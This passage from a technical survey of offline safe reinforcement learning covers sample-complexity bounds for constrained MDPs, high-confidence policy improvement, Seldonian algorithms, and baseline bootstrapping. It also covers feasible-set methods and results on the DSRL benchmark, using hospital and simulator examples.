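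Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvari (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determine how much harder the strict goal is when there are S states and A actions. Their learner has a simulator and draws the same number of samples from every state-action pair. This amounts to a fixed dataset with uniform coverage, for which C is at most SA. Up to logarithms, with ε in units of return, the total number of samples needed is

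relaxed: n = S A / ((1−γ)³ε²)

strict: n = S A / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

The relaxed rate is the same as for an ordinary MDP, so a cost limit requires almost no extra data if small violations are acceptable. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict goal. The strict rate is the relaxed rate multiplied by 1/((1−γ)²ζ²), or 1/m². With 1,000 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the relaxed rate is 3.2 × 10⁷. The strict rate is 3.2 × 10⁹ if ζ = 2 and 3.2 × 10¹¹ if ζ = 0.2.

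### Why strictness depends on the margin

To avoid any violation, a learner whose cost estimates may be wrong by Δ has to aim for a limit of τ − Δ. It can meet this lower limit by following the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and π* otherwise. This lowers the cost by at least Δ and the return by at most Δ/(ζ(1−γ)). For the loss in return to be at most ε, Δ can be at most mε. The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within mε instead of ε, and because the number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the error, it needs 1/m² times as many.

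No method can avoid this. Suppose a hospital makes one decision per patient and allows a harm rate of 0.2. A weak drug has no benefit and harms 10% of patients, so ζ = 0.1. A strong drug always gives a reward of 1, but it harms 20% of patients in one world and 20.6% in another. The hospital can give the strong drug to everyone in the first world, but to at most 94.3% of patients in the second.

To get a return within 0.05 of the best, a strict learner has to tell these worlds apart, because it must give the strong drug to at least 95% of patients in the first world but to fewer in the second. By the lemma for two worlds with similar data, doing this with probability above 3/4 in both worlds takes about 4,500 records of the strong drug. A relaxed learner can give everyone the strong drug, because exceeding the limit by 0.006 is acceptable. If the second harm rate were 26%, the relaxed learner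 would also have to tell the worlds apart, but the lemma would require only about 50 records.

A hospital that sets its limit close to the lowest achievable harm rate needs a great deal of data to learn a policy that strictly meets that limit. Hong and colleagues consider the Slater condition mild because one can always loosen the limit slightly. But loosening it gives up the original limit, which may be the one that matters.

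### Other settings

When there are several cost limits, a single policy has to satisfy all of them with a margin. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, published in 2025, takes each policy's smallest margin and defines ζ as the largest of these values. If one policy has margins of 0.3 and 0.05 and another has margins of 0.1 and 0.1, their smallest margins are 0.05 and 0.1, so the second policy gives the larger ζ.

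*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the relaxed and strict goals for linear processes, again with a simulator. The linear model matters because the rates of Vaswani and colleagues grow with the number of states.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) replaces the discounted return with the long-run average reward per step. For each state-action pair, the strict bound is of order

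(B + H) / (ζ²ε²)

up to logarithms. H measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward, and B measures how long a policy can spend in states that it eventually leaves for good. ζ is the margin in average cost per step. The algorithm tightens the limit by εζ/32, in line with the mixing argument. It then solves a discounted problem with a very long horizon. For B + H = 10 and ε = ζ = 0.1, the effective horizon is 128,000 steps.

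Liu, Li and Yang show that a learner without a simulator can reach similar rates by exploring. With episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for the strict one. They keep ζ out of the relaxed rate by loosening the limit slightly, so that π* meets the loosened limit with a margin however small ζ is.

### The strict goal under partial coverage

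These lower bounds do not determine how much data a learner needs when the records cover only π*. The strict lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues applies to any dataset drawn from a distribution chosen in advance, because someone with a simulator could produce such a dataset. But under partial coverage, the data can depend on which policy is best. In the tree example, an expert who knows the good leaf could collect the records.

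An ordinary MDP is a constrained MDP whose cost limit has no effect, so the lower bound of Li and colleagues for partial coverage also applies to constrained MDPs, but that bound does not contain ζ.

The two-drug example shows that meeting the limit strictly also takes more data here. If a share q of the records concerns the strong drug, C* is about 1/q. Since the learner has to detect a difference in harm of about ζε, it needs on the order of C*/(ζ²ε²) records in total. If one record in ten concerns the strong drug, the example requires 45,000 records instead of 4,500.

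The example has only one decision, so it cannot show how the amount of extra data grows with the horizon. Hong and Tewari reach the strict goal for linear processes by tightening the limit, but they assume that the data cover two policies. A likely reason is that the mixing argument compares the learner with a mixture of π* and the safest policy. Their bound for the relaxed goal contains a factor of 1/m², as does PDCA's, although with uniform coverage the relaxed rate does not depend on the margin. Neither paper shows whether partial coverage makes this factor necessary or whether a better analysis could remove it.

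## Guarantees before a new policy is used

The sample bounds for cost limits guarantee nothing if the dataset is too small, and a hospital usually cannot tell whether it is. A learner that may refuse to answer can offer a guarantee at any sample size. If the records don't provide enough evidence for a new policy, the learner returns none, and the hospital keeps its current one. The requirement is

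Pr(the learner returns a policy π with J_c(π) > τ) ≤ δ

where the probability is over the datasets that the hospital might have collected. A similar requirement protects the return, with J(π) < J(π_b) as the event to avoid, where π_b is now the hospital's current policy.

Suppose J_c(π) is the share of patients who have a violation under policy π, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A policy within the limit may still lead to violations for up to 10% of patients. If many hospitals each collected records and ran the learner, up to 5% of them could get a policy that exceeds the limit. A limit on expected cost, as in a constrained MDP, involves only τ. A learner that enforces such a limit using its own estimates can exceed it in far more than 5% of runs. If it picks a policy with an estimated violation rate of exactly 0.1, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the policy exceeds the limit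 half the time.

### The evidence for one policy

Suppose first that the hospital has already tried the new policy on n patients, and 8% of them had a violation. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1−δ, the true rate is at most

observed rate + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where b is the range of each patient's contribution, which is 1 here. Certifying a rate below 0.1 requires the second term to be at most 0.02. For δ = 0.05, this takes about 3,750 patients, slightly more than the 3,608 in the California records, and all of them would have to receive the untested policy.

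With old records, importance sampling reweights each patient's outcome. If the weights reach 10, then b is 10. Since n grows with b², the same certificate requires about 375,000 patients. In the earlier example with 20 steps and two actions, the weights reach about a million, and the certificate requires about 4 × 10¹⁵ patients.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce this number by capping each weighted return X at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. With Y = min(X, c) and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound is

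J(π) ≥ average of Y − √( 2 Var(Y) ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1))

Here Var(Y) is the variance of Y in the data. The threshold c appears directly only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n. Because c must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, they choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest.

Checking a limit on violations requires an upper bound on their rate, but capping would make violations look rarer than they are. The analyst can instead compute a lower bound on the share of patients without a violation and require it to be at least 0.9. This also works if the new policy uses treatments that never appear in the records, because importance sampling then underestimates that share and the lower bound remains valid. For weights that reach 10 and have an average square of 2.2, the bound with c = 10 needs about 30,000 patients instead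 of 375,000 if violations are unrelated to the weights.

Thomas and colleagues test the bound on 100,000 Mountain Car trajectories of 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return is over a billion, but the largest in the data is about 316. The average is 0.191, and their 95% lower bound is 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the return cannot be negative.

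They also simulate online advertising, using a model trained on data from a large company's website. The current policy gets 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps, and the new one gets 0.086. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy is better takes two million trajectories. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many within weeks, but a hospital cannot.

### One test for one candidate

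These bounds apply to a policy chosen without looking at the test data. A learner searches through many policies, and one of them may appear safe by luck, as with the earlier mixture of 20 policies. If each unsafe policy has probability δ of passing the test, testing k of them on the same data can raise the probability of an error to kδ.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by splitting the data:

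1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate. This is the policy with the highest predicted return among those that seem likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

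The test set is not used to choose the policy, so the error probability stays at δ no matter how many policies the search considers. If a fifth of the data is used for training, a test set of 3,750 patients requires about 4,700 patients in total.

Another option is to test each of k candidates at level δ/k, so that the error probabilities add up to at most δ. In the Hoeffding example, this takes about 7,900 patients for 27 candidates and 21,000 for a million. The learner can then return any candidate that passes. With a split, it can test only one candidate, because trying the second-best on the same test set could raise the error probability above δ. With either method, refusing to return a new policy is safe only if the hospital's current policy is acceptable.

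When the training set is small, the search tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on that data but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict the search to mixtures of a new policy, with weight α, and the current policy, with weight 1−α. They choose α by cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training set. With α = 0.5, an action the current policy takes 40% of the time can have a probability between 20% and 70% under the mixture.

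Thomas and colleagues also compare the capped bound with two approximate ones. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and the bootstrap estimates its distribution by resampling the data. Approximate bounds can need much less data. In the Hoeffding example without weights, a normal approximation needs about 500 patients instead of 3,750. On Mountain Car, the exact bound can certify an improvement from 900 trajectories, or from 400 with cross-validation. They also run a version that collects new data with each accepted policy. With the bootstrap, this version finds improvements after as few as 50 trajectories and wrongly accepts a policy less than 0.6% of the time in all three test problems, although the allowed rate is 5%.

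Later methods also use approximations so they need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment, and *PERRY* (2025) builds confidence intervals from both real and synthetic data.

Repeated updates add to the risk. The 2015 paper bounds the error probability over k rounds by 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ. If a hospital updates its policy every month with δ = 0.05, the bound over a year is 60%.

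### Harm as the user defines it

The 2015 method protects only the return. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) let the user choose a measure of harm g, such as J_c(π) − τ. They call an algorithm Seldonian if the probability that it returns a solution with g above zero is at most δ. An algorithm is quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is normally distributed. The user has to recognise harm in a record but does not need to know which policies cause it or how large a penalty would prevent it.

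One experiment used entrance exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods overestimate men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian versions keep this gap within the chosen limit of 0.05, with slightly larger prediction errors. In a similar synthetic problem, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm needs about 10,000 records before it returns a solution more than half the time, and the exact version needs about 300,000.

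Their reinforcement learning experiment simulates an adult with type 1 diabetes. The policy is a formula for the insulin dose before each meal, with two adjustable parameters. A doctor proposes a range for each parameter, and the system draws a random pair of values every day. The algorithm then considers 27 narrower regions, each a quarter the size of the original, and must not choose a region that makes low blood sugar more common. It uses t-tests that divide δ = 0.05 among the candidates, and does not split the data.

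In 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes finds a new region after one month of data and always does after five months. It never increases low blood sugar. The same algorithm without the constraint often increases it, even though its reward penalises low blood sugar.

This small amount of data is enough because the policy makes only one random choice a day, so ratios don't multiply over time. To evaluate a region, the algorithm can average the outcomes on the days when the parameters fell inside it, which are about a quarter of the total. The experimenters also know the probability of every choice because they designed the randomisation, whereas ordinary hospital records have neither advantage.

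### Keeping the current policy where records are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping is applied separately to each state and action, whereas a test accepts or rejects a whole policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) set a minimum number of records, N_min, for each state-action pair. If a pair has fewer, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the current policy does. The remaining probability goes to the other action with the highest estimated value.

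Suppose doctors in some state give drug A to 50% of patients, drug B to 30% and drug C to 20%, and only C has too few records. If B looks better than A, the new policy gives B to 80% and C to 20%. VI-LCB would probably stop using C. Keeping C at 20% makes the new policy easier to compare with current practice, since an error in C's estimated value affects both policies equally in that state.

With probability at least 1−δ, the learned policy's return is at least J(π_b) − ζ, where

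ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( 2 ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / N_min ) − estimated improvement

Here V_max is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is the difference between the two policies' returns in a model fitted to the data. The designer chooses N_min, so a few rare state-action pairs do not ruin the bound. Raising N_min shrinks the first term but leaves fewer decisions to improve.

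The bound is too loose to be useful in the experiments. In one experiment, a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and γ = 0.95, the largest possible return is 1, but the first term of the bound is about 128 for N_min = 20 and δ = 0.05. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require an N_min of about 33 million. N_min also has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, S, because S appears in an exponent inside the logarithm.

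In practice, small thresholds work well. On the grid, where the current policy has a return of 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, Laroche and colleagues generate 100,000 datasets and look at the worst 1% of runs. Planning with the fitted model improves the average return but sometimes produces disastrous policies, even from large datasets. This happens because the current policy takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice in the data, and the planner relies on those few records. Baseline bootstrapping avoids these failures, though it has slight losses with ten trajectories and a low N_min.

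They also test random processes with 50 states. When the current policy is very good, only the bootstrapping methods remain safe in the worst 1% of runs. When it is poor, ordinary planning is also safe and improves faster on small datasets.

A variant may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it, so it could stop giving drug C. This variant has no guarantee of safe improvement, but it does better in most of the experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit on how far the policy can move where the data are uncertain, and reports gains in both safety and average return.

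For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues use neural networks and replace exact counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. In a simulated helicopter task, this method improves on the current policy on average and in the worst 10% of runs if the threshold is at least 8, while ordinary DQN produces a policy worse than the current one. The theorem assumes exact counts and a finite set of states, so it does not cover the neural network version.

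The original guarantee also covers only return, so a policy could satisfy it and still cause more harm. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas, Pineau and Laroche, 2021) adds safety constraints.

### Certifying the training data

A certificate can apply to the data instead of the policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) assume that the records contain no costs for individual steps. Someone compares pairs of short clips and marks the safer one in each. A neural network learns a safety score for states from these comparisons. The algorithm then ranks trajectories by their average score, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them.

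To choose the threshold, the algorithm draws 200 random trajectories and checks whether each one exceeded its cost budget. It tests a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed. Each test can use the full δ, because the algorithm can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The designer must fix the scores and the list before the algorithm draws the trajectories.

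The certificate limits the share of unsafe trajectories in the selected training set. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw, the algorithm does not certify a set in which this share exceeds α. Haroon and Fleming mainly use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The strictest threshold keeps the top 15% of trajectories, which include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. It passes only if at most about four of those 30 are unsafe.

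The certificate does not limit the cost of the policy learned from these data. On 15 simulated robot tasks, 12 policies keep their average cost within the budget, but the algorithm certifies the training data for only four tasks. In Swimmer, one of the uncertified tasks, 14.5% of the selected trajectories are unsafe, well below 25%, but the policy's average cost is 59, almost three times the budget of 20. Even a policy trained only on safe Swimmer trajectories has an average cost of 37, which Haroon and Fleming attribute to errors in imitation.

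They also certify the policies themselves by running them in the simulator. The resulting upper bound on expected cost is within the budget for 10 of the 15 tasks. A hospital would have to use the policy on patients to obtain such a certificate.

Every method that can refuse to return a policy also has another limitation. Its guarantee bounds the probability of returning a harmful policy, but the share of returned policies that are harmful can be much higher. If a learner returns a policy for only 10% of datasets and δ = 0.05, up to half of those policies could be harmful. On the Ant task, Haroon and Fleming's algorithm certifies the data in less than 1% of random draws, and all of those certificates are wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the algorithm certifies similar data and dividing δ by that rate.

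### What the guarantees assume

The tests assume that future patients resemble past ones. Suppose 20% of past patients were severely ill, and the new policy has a violation rate of 20% for them and 5% for everyone else, so the overall rate is 8%. If the severe share later rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 11%, which is over the limit. More old records would only make the hospital more confident in the outdated figure. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes.

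Importance sampling also requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Suppose a new policy always gives drug B, which causes violations in 15% of patients, and doctors gave B to half of all patients regardless of their condition. If the analyst believes doctors gave it to only 45%, each weight is 1/0.45 instead of 2. The estimated share of patients without a violation is then 94% instead of 85%, and with enough records a policy that breaks the limit will pass the test. The average weight would reveal the mistake here because it would be 1.11 instead of 1, but this check is less reliable over 20 steps, where an error of 5% in every ratio can change a weight by a factor of 2.7. Hidden confounding causes the same kind of error.

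Baseline bootstrapping does not need importance weights, but the current policy must be known so that the method can copy it. Its theory also assumes that this policy produced the data. When Laroche and colleagues use data from random actions, the method still does better than its competitors but is no longer completely safe with small datasets and low thresholds. A hospital would have to estimate its current policy, and the estimate is least reliable where records are scarce.

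A certificate covers only the recorded cost. If staff record only 80% of violations, a certified rate of 10% allows a true rate of 12.5%. Haroon and Fleming take all their labels from the simulator's cost function, so their main results do not show how well the method works with human judgements. The guarantee from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues also excludes harms that the user did not think to define. In their insulin experiment, the reward discourages high blood sugar, but the guarantee covers only low blood sugar.

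## Constraints at every step and what benchmarks show

A certificate that J_c(π) ≤ τ limits harm only on average. Suppose a hospital allows an average of one hour of dangerously low blood pressure per patient. A policy that keeps 95% of patients out of danger and leaves the other 5% in danger for 20 hours each meets this limit exactly. A hard constraint requires that no patient ever enter an unsafe state, so it rules this policy out.

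Since costs are never negative, a hard constraint amounts to an expected-cost limit of τ = 0. The earlier guarantees do not help at this limit because no policy can have a cost below zero. The Slater constant m is therefore zero, and sample bounds that contain 1/m, such as the one Ko and colleagues prove for PDOCRL, become infinite. A trial also cannot establish a violation rate of exactly zero, since a true rate of 0.1% is still plausible after 3,000 patients without a violation. Methods for hard constraints therefore start by determining whether a policy can still avoid harm from a given state.

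### States that a policy can keep safe

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step. In each step, the driver changes v by at most 1, and then the car moves. A state is unsafe only if d is zero or less. At v = 3, the car travels 2 + 1 = 3 metres before it can stop, so the driver can avoid the wall only if d is at least 4. At d = 3, the car is still in a safe state, but a collision is unavoidable.

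The feasible set contains the states from which some policy can stay safe forever. Let h(s) be positive if s is unsafe and negative otherwise, and let

V_h(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t)

A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. This definition comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds the set in rounds. It starts with all safe states, and each round keeps only those with an action that is certain to lead to a state still in the set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for k more steps. For the car at v = 3, the smallest distance in the set is 1 at the start, 3 after one round and 4 from the second round on.

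### Estimating the feasible set from records

FISOR, a method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, estimates V_h with a variant of the Bellman update:

Q_h(s, a) = (1−γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }

where V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h(s′, a′) over all actions. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use the same update with h = −1 in safe states and h = 25 in unsafe ones. If a violation is unavoidable in exactly k steps, the update gives the state a value of −1 + 26γᵏ. For γ = 0.99, this stays positive up to k = 324, so even an exact calculation would miss an unavoidable violation further away than that.

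Taking the lowest value over all actions would favour untested actions whose hazard the network underestimates. Both methods therefore use only recorded actions and replace the minimum with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to low values. Keswani and colleagues weight errors on the low side nine times as heavily as errors on the high side. If each recorded action in a state either keeps the car safe forever or causes a crash in the next step, one safe action is enough to make the state feasible. With these settings, however, the estimate falls to zero only if at least 73% of the recorded actions are safe.

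This may partly explain why FISOR is cautious in a test by Wang and Zhang. They simulate a car that steers around a circular obstacle, give each offline method 200,000 recorded transitions, and compare the learned sets with a numerical solution. FISOR accepts no infeasible states but rejects 5.5% of the feasible ones. Their method, MoViL, trains a classifier in each round and keeps a state if it estimates that at least 10% of the recorded actions lead back into the set. It rejects 0.6% of feasible states and accepts 0.4% of infeasible ones.

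They also prove that such a threshold works under certain conditions. Suppose that in every state of some safe region, the behaviour policy stays in the region with probability at least α. If the threshold is higher than the classifier's largest overestimate, and at most α minus its largest underestimate, the learned set includes the whole region and no infeasible states. This is another coverage condition, because safe actions have to be common enough in the data. The theorem also requires deterministic transitions and an error bound that holds in every state, which a neural network does not provide.

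If the learner wrongly classifies states as infeasible, the policy gives up reward to avoid dangers that do not exist. If it wrongly classifies them as feasible, the policy can enter a state from which it cannot avoid a violation. Keswani and colleagues count both errors while running their trained policies. On three tasks with violations, their network had classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation as feasible. Across five tasks, it classified between 9% and 32% of the safe steps as infeasible. Some of the steps that preceded a violation may have been correctly classified as feasible, because a policy can still reach a violation from a feasible state if it later makes a mistake.

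### Four kinds of practical method

Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), from 2022, trains one action-value network for reward and one for cost. The cost network assigns high costs to actions unlike those in the data, and the reward network counts no value from future actions whose estimated cost is over the limit. If the cost estimates are too high, few actions fall within the limit and the policy gets almost no reward.

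COptiDICE, also from 2022, searches for weights that turn the data distribution into an occupancy measure with a high return and an estimated cost within the limit. It then imitates the weighted records, and Ko and colleagues show that this step can fail.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from 2023, does not estimate values at all. It is a sequence model, like those used for text, and it learns to predict the next recorded action from recent history, the return still to come and the cost still to come. To use it, one requests a return and a cost budget, and the same model can serve many budgets. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that with unlimited data it follows the policy

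π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) × Pr(F | s, a) / Pr(F | s)

where F is the requested pair of return and cost, and the probabilities describe the recorded behaviour.

This formula can favor actions that achieved the requested result only by luck. Suppose a cautious route always gives a return of 5 at zero cost, while a shortcut gives a return of 10 but ends in a crash half the time. If the user requests a return of 10 at zero cost, the model always takes the shortcut, because no other route has produced that pair, and it crashes half the time.

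Requests for a combination of return and cost that is rare in the data are also unreliable. If recorded trajectories achieve the requested combination with probability at least α, Bai and colleagues' bound on the gap between the request and the result grows as (1/α + 2)H², for episodes of H steps. The bound is about 84 times as large when α is 0.001 as when it is 0.1. Their remedy adds a cost penalty with a Lagrange multiplier and gives more weight to trajectories with a good balance of return and cost.

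FISOR represents the fourth kind. After estimating the feasible set, it trains the policy to maximise return in feasible states and to minimise future violations elsewhere. The policy imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage over the other recorded actions. Keswani and colleagues point out that this magnifies errors. If the errors in the advantage are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of a weight, relative to its squared mean, is

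exp(σ²/κ²) − 1

where κ is a temperature that the designer sets. This is 1.7 for σ = κ and 54 for σ = 2κ. In practice FISOR caps the weights, which limits the variance but treats all actions above the cap alike. Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, keeps the two regions but moves each recorded action a little in the direction that improves the relevant value estimate.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, adapt feasible sets to expected-cost limits. Let V_c and Q_c be the lowest expected future costs that any policy can achieve from a state, or from a state and action. Their method, BCRL, carries a budget B along with the state, allows only actions with Q_c(s, a) ≤ B, and updates the budget after each step:

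B′ = V_c(s′) + (B − Q_c(s, a))/γ

Simply subtracting each cost from the budget fails when transitions are random. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an action costs nothing now and is equally likely to lead to a state where a further cost of 2 is unavoidable or to one where all further cost can be avoided. Its expected cost is 1, so a budget of 1 allows it. Subtraction leaves the budget at 1, so no action fits in the first state. The formula instead sets the budget to 2 in the first state and 0 in the second. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that follows these rules meets the expected-cost limit if V_c and Q_c are exact. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier, but a patient can still exceed the limit by chance.

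### The DSRL benchmark

Most papers on these methods report results on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu, Guo and colleagues released in 2023. It has 38 simulated tasks. In the 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, robots steer around hazards or run without breaking a speed limit. The eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks have a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot move along a corridor or a circle. The nine MetaDrive tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three levels of traffic. The data come from training safe reinforcement learning algorithms online in the simulators, so the datasets mix safe and unsafe trajectories of varying quality.

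The normalised reward is 0 for the lowest return in the dataset and 1 for the highest. The normalised cost is the average total cost per episode divided by the limit τ, and a policy counts as safe if this is at most 1. The standard limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other tasks, and papers average the results over the three limits. Keswani and colleagues use stricter limits of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. The table compares their results on 26 tasks with those that Brahmanage and Kumar report for all 38 tasks at the standard limits. Rewards are averages over tasks.

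| Method | Within strict limits (of 26) | Reward | Within standard limits (of 38) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data | 0 | 0.53 | | |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | | | 31 | 0.34 |
| CPQ | 12 | 0.09 | 19 (of 37) | 0.21 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.46 |
| CDT | 10 | 0.49 | 21 | 0.54 |
| LSPC, which learns a compressed space of safe actions | 15 | 0.51 | 20 | 0.49 |
| CAPS, which switches between several policies | | | 34 | 0.40 |
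| FISOR | 26 | 0.36 | | |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.46 | | |
| BCRL | | | 38 | 0.49 |

At the strict limits, only FISOR and FOCAL are safe on every task. Compared with imitating all the data, which is never safe, FISOR earns 0.17 less reward and FOCAL 0.07 less. CPQ stays within the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks, but its rewards there are all below zero, so it does worse than the worst recorded trajectory.

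Imitating only the safe trajectories is a surprisingly strong baseline, meeting the standard limits more often than CPQ, COptiDICE or CDT. Wang and Zhang's MoViL builds on this baseline by imitating the best fifth of the trajectories with a cost of at most 10 and overriding an action only when a safety network assigns it low confidence. With τ = 10, MoViL stays within the limit on all 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive tasks. Its average reward is 0.56 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.58 on MetaDrive, with average costs of 0.04 and 0.03. Without the safety network, imitation gets a slightly higher reward on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but its cost comes close to the limit.

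None of these scores tests whether a method satisfies a hard constraint, even when the method was designed for one. FOCAL's cost rounds to 0.00 on only ten of the 26 tasks. Those ten include CarCircle, where a car drives in a circle, but Keswani and colleagues' separate count of classification errors includes violations on that task.

An average cost below the limit can also hide a dangerous policy. FOCAL counts as safe on the task CarGoal2 because its cost over three training runs has a mean of 0.65, but the standard deviation is 1.10. Costs cannot be negative, so one run must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit.

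### One baseline, several scores

The same baseline can score very differently in different papers. On AntRun, where a four-legged robot runs along a corridor, Keswani and colleagues report a reward of 0.15 and a cost of 0 for LSPC, Brahmanage and Kumar report 0.66 and 1.43, and Wang and Zhang report 0.94 and 1.46. Different limits and training lengths may explain some of this variation.

On the MetaDrive task with easy roads and dense traffic, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.25 for FISOR at a limit of 5, a total cost of about 1.3 per episode. Wang and Zhang report 1.26 at a limit of 10, or 12.6 per episode. The different limits cannot easily explain this gap, because FISOR aims for no violations and the limit should not affect what it learns.

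CPQ's rewards and normalised costs, by contrast, are identical in these two papers on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, although one paper divides the costs by 5 and the other by 10. A normalised cost of 4.37 on one task would mean a total cost of about 22 in one paper and 44 in the other. At least one of the papers probably uses numbers from a different limit than the one it states. Small differences between methods in such tables are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

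### Data without violations

All these methods learn what is dangerous from recorded violations. If there are none, h is −1 in every record, and the methods classify every state as feasible. The data would look the same whether there were no dangers or people had always stepped in just in time. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of operators who stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The last recorded state is safe, but without the operator the robot's momentum would have caused a collision.

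Their method, PROCO, gets the missing information from elsewhere:

1. A person describes the safety constraint and the meaning of the state variables in words.
2. A language model turns the description into a cost function, with instructions to mark states close to danger as unsafe too.
3. If up to 100 unsafe transitions are available, the function must flag all of them. It must also flag a share of the safe records within a range that the designer sets. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
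4. A set of dynamics models, trained on the safe records, simulates what would happen after recorded states under slightly random actions. PROCO keeps the simulated trajectories that contain a violation.
5. An ordinary offline method learns from the real and simulated data, using the worst prediction of the set of models.

Marking states near a hazard as unsafe shortens the simulations needed to predict a violation. In Xue and colleagues' analysis, the effect of model error grows with the number of steps between an infeasible state and the violation. A model of the car needs several steps to predict a crash, but only one or two to predict a violation if the cost function counts being within two metres of the wall as unsafe.

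On Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe data, they report that safety performance improves by more than 400% over the original algorithms and imitation baselines. But the guarantee assumes that one of the learned models is correct even for actions and states that never appear in the data. This assumption is reasonable when predicting that a car will keep rolling, but less so when predicting a patient's response to an untested dose. If the data contains no recorded violations, it can't show that the cost function overlooks a danger.

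### What the simulators take for granted

DSRL satisfies several assumptions that hospital records may not. The simulator records every cost, and computer programs chose the actions, so no doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient influenced them. The data include trajectories from policies trained to be safe as well as unsafe trajectories, which probably gives good coverage of at least one decent policy. Xiao and colleagues' objection to benchmark data from near-optimal policies applies here too. However, safe behaviour is sometimes rare, and in three of the speed-limit datasets fewer than 3% of trajectories have no cost.

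The methods need far less data on these tasks than the theoretical bound implies. With γ = 0.99, C* = 2, a log term of 20, and a margin and accuracy of 0.1, the bound of Ko and colleagues is about 10⁸ records before constants. Keswani and colleagues train FOCAL on roughly 620,000 records, a quarter of the data for a running robot, and get a reward of 0.90 with no cost. This suggests that these tasks are much easier than the worst case, but a hospital's problem may not be.

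The test closest to real records is a ship navigation task by Brahmanage and Kumar, which uses about 125,000 recorded voyages in the Singapore Strait. The human captains are within 555 metres of another ship 30% of the time. BCRL lowers this to 26% and reaches the destination in 88% of runs. A competing method lowers it to 11% but never reaches the destination. Even this test is a simulation in which the other ships repeat their recorded paths and cannot react.

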